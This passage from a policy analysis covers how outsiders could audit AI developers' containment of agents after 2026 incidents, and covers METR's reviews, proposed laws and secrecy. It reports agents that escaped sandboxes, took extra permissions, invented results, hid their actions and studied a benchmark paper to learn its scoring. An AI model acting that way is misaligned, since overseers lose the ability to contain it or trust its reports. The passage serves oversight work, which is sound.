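| Bonus criteria | Containment counted as much as speed | Releases and test scores counted, containment did not | Criteria that managers ignored |

The time between alert and action is useful only if the auditor divides it into stages. Nearly all of OpenAI's delay in September came after a person had begun to review the alert, which seems to fit the incentive explanation. But if staff messages confirm that people were waiting for an automatic stop, unfinished tools and poor instructions explain the delay better than reluctance does.

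Auditors need similar care when interpreting managers' overrides of the security team. Suppose the team asks to postpone 40 tests in a year. Managers refuse 2 of the 20 requests made in ordinary weeks and 12 of the 20 made in the weeks before a release. Pressure to release could explain the difference, but so could a shortage of security staff. If the team was busiest before releases and slow to complete its checks, managers may have faced longer delays. The auditor could look separately at requests that needed no work from the security team, such as keeping a test paused over a weekend. If managers refused those as well, a staff shortage would not explain those refusals.

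Bonus criteria are the weakest evidence in the table, because a reward can exist without influencing a particular decision. They become more informative if the auditor can compare teams. If two teams had similar staff and tools but only one earned bonuses for fast results, and that team skipped more checks, the bonus is a plausible cause.

None of these records would rule out misjudgement, which in the spending model had the same effect as fear of delay. To tell the two apart, an auditor would need to know what staff believed beforehand. OpenAI's safety case for the September run put two assumptions in writing before the run began, so an auditor could ask who had doubted them and what happened to the objection. If estimates of the danger fell as a deadline approached, with no new evidence, incentives had probably influenced the judgement.

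The auditor would also need a history of earlier anomalies. In a letter to OpenAI released through Capitol Releases (2026), a senator cites an OpenAI employee's remark in Time magazine that "related incidents have been happening for a while" inside the company. The senator asks for a list of every case in which OpenAI's agents escaped containment. A list with dates and the company's response to each case could show whether staff had gradually come to accept more serious behaviour, as engineers did before the Challenger disaster.

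The history has to include the false alarms, because an ignored warning looks obvious after an intrusion. The responders' advice would be easier to understand if hacking tests had set off hundreds of harmless alerts about port sweeps in the months before 27 June, and much harder to defend if such alerts had been rare.

Even full access would not reveal everything, because people make some decisions aloud and staff who expect an audit may write less down. An auditor can partly make up for this by interviewing people separately, including former employees.

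### Who can ask for what

Voluntary reviews have so far concentrated on the models. METR's July proposal for investigating serious incidents would give outside researchers much more access than OpenAI did. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, the researchers would run every model involved, read complete transcripts, interview staff and search the training data for similar behaviour. In the most thorough version, the developer would retrain a model without part of the data to see whether the behaviour disappeared. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months and suggests a narrower first inquiry to establish the basic facts sooner.

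METR mainly uses "root cause" to mean whatever in a model's training or use led it to misbehave. It also asks which safeguards were active and whether the planned repairs would work, so its proposal covers part of containment. But investigators could answer all of METR's questions about training without explaining why OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July. The proposed staff interviews would be the natural place to ask about the restart.

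METR's Frontier Risk Report, published in May 2026, drew on the most capable internal models of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and on non-public information about how the companies used them. According to The Decoder, the report documented 44 incidents in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. Some agents had escaped sandboxes or gained extra permissions, while others had invented results or hidden what they had done. In its *Progress Report* (2026), METR summarises its conclusion that agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

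The Frontier Risk Report therefore warned all four companies about sandbox escapes before the summer, which makes it harder for any of them to claim that the danger was unforeseeable. However, a review that depends on what developers know can miss incidents they have not discovered. Anthropic's agents had broken into third parties' systems in January, but Anthropic did not find out until August, so the case could not have been among the 44.

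Since then, outside reviewers have gained more access to Anthropic, on terms that vary considerably from one review to the next.

| Review of Anthropic in 2026 | Access | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR on misalignment, published 20 October | The internal version of one risk report | Could veto or redact |
| METR on AI-assisted research, published 5 November | A private risk report, internal data and staff interviews | Could redact any non-public information, and METR could disclose that it had |
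| SecureBio on chemical and biological weapons | A chapter of the August risk report | Must approve publication |
| METR's embedded team, announced 15 October | Roughly that of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff | Can require narrow redactions, which METR can challenge publicly |

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) state that Anthropic redacted nothing and that they changed none of their conclusions. They call their review relatively lightweight. They had agreed to its terms before Anthropic announced the new arrangements.

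The embedded team has the best chance of auditing containment. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, a Reuters report, says that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and access to internal systems, and can publish findings about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices without its approval. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic wants the evaluators' access to extend to training and safeguards, and encourages its staff to share information with them as they would with a colleague. That access should cover Anthropic's internal test environments. It is less clear whether it covers contractor-run environments, where the most serious incidents happened, because Anthropic's own staff may not have full access to those.

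Customer data, model architecture and legally privileged information remain off limits to the embedded team. Excluding privileged information is reasonable in itself, but after an incident it could deny the team the best evidence about who decided what. If a company's lawyers direct the internal investigation, they may be able to treat its interviews and findings as privileged.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to financial regulators' practice of placing examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The main difference is that Anthropic and OpenAI choose their evaluators, whereas a bank cannot choose its examiners or ask them to leave. NDTV reports that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, though Anthropic later became more flexible.

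METR is funded by donations and is not paid by Anthropic, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Donors had committed about $71 million in the six months to August. METR's chief executive, Beth Barnes, says it still struggles to hire enough researchers, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* Auditors therefore face the same shortage of specialists as the developers they examine.

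Audits required by law will help with containment only if they cover the right systems. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028. An audit that covers only the products customers use would have missed nearly all the serious incidents of 2026, which happened in training and testing. At least one of Irregular's environments was open for about six months, so it could have opened and closed between two annual audits. An annual auditor would therefore do better to examine the record of a developer's automatic checks than to rely on the state of the systems that week. TechRadar proposes a similar division of labour, borrowed from the US nuclear industry, in which automatic controls act first, staff on site act second, and an outside body mainly audits both.

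California's proposed register of auditors is meant to help developers and the public identify qualified auditors. It cannot give an auditor access, but it could affect how auditors are paid if it discouraged them from depending on a single client. An auditor that depends on one developer's fees is in much the same position as Irregular was when it left disclosure to its customers.

The White House accord of 29 September, which Anthropic and five other companies signed, provides for outside auditors but is voluntary. Irregular is not a signatory, so the accord would cover its test environments only if a developer's auditor also examined the work of the developer's contractors. In October, the administration went further and told AI companies to notify the victims of incidents and fix the problems, according to The Insider. Notifying victims does not inform the public or other developers,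 who may have the same weakness. The government's new Super Intelligence Force said Anthropic had told it that the activity in the company's latest cases was over. An audit could check such an assurance by examining the configuration for the open route and searching recent network records for signs of use.

None of these arrangements clearly gives an outsider the power to compel a developer to provide budgets, staff messages and testimony. The federal body that Arnold and Llerena propose would have that power. As quoted by Common Dreams, they also want it to be able to work with outside experts such as METR, because no existing agency has both the mandate and the expertise to investigate the technical facts. This proposal is the most complete, since government investigators could examine the developer's decisions while the specialists examined the agents and the sandbox, but it would also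 take the longest to set up.

### Secrecy

Developers have a serious reason to resist publishing what auditors find. Attackers can use a detailed account of a sandbox to decide where to look for weaknesses, especially if some have no fix yet. Agents may also read the account. OpenAI's agents studied the published paper on ExploitGym to work out how the test would score them. An agent with web access, or a later model trained on the account, could similarly learn about the sandbox meant to contain it.

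The argument for secrecy is strong for unrepaired flaws, exact network rules and the details of monitors, but weak for most of what the public needs to know. An attacker gains almost nothing from learning how many environments an auditor checked, how many were open, how long staff took to stop a run, or whether the developer has fixed the problem. Software companies already do something similar when they release the repair for a flaw before describing it. OpenAI and Anthropic have also published long accounts of their own failures, which suggests that developers can disclose useful information without revealing everything.

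Confidential review with public conclusions is therefore a sensible compromise. The auditor sees the details, and readers learn the scope, the results and whether the developer removed anything important. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) is evidence that this can produce conclusions the developer would not have chosen. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. It also said the public risk report had understated how much Anthropic's research was speeding up.

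When evidence is withheld, readers have to trust the auditor. Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing its more detailed estimates. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder for others to check. He defended them on the grounds that the details were commercially sensitive and could help competitors go faster. Commercial sensitivity is a poor reason to withhold a containment failure, since nearly every failure is commercially sensitive. An audit agreement could limit redactions to details that would help someone attack a system, and set a date for publishing those details after the repair. A second auditor with the same access could check the first one's conclusions without making anything public.

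Every additional auditor also holds information worth stealing. In August, METR disclosed two security incidents from earlier in the year. In one, attackers stole a key for using publicly available models, and in the other, attackers systematically probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. An auditor can lower the risk by examining the most sensitive material on the developer's machines, as METR's embedded team can with the hardware Anthropic supplies. It can also take away only its conclusions and the evidence needed to defend them.
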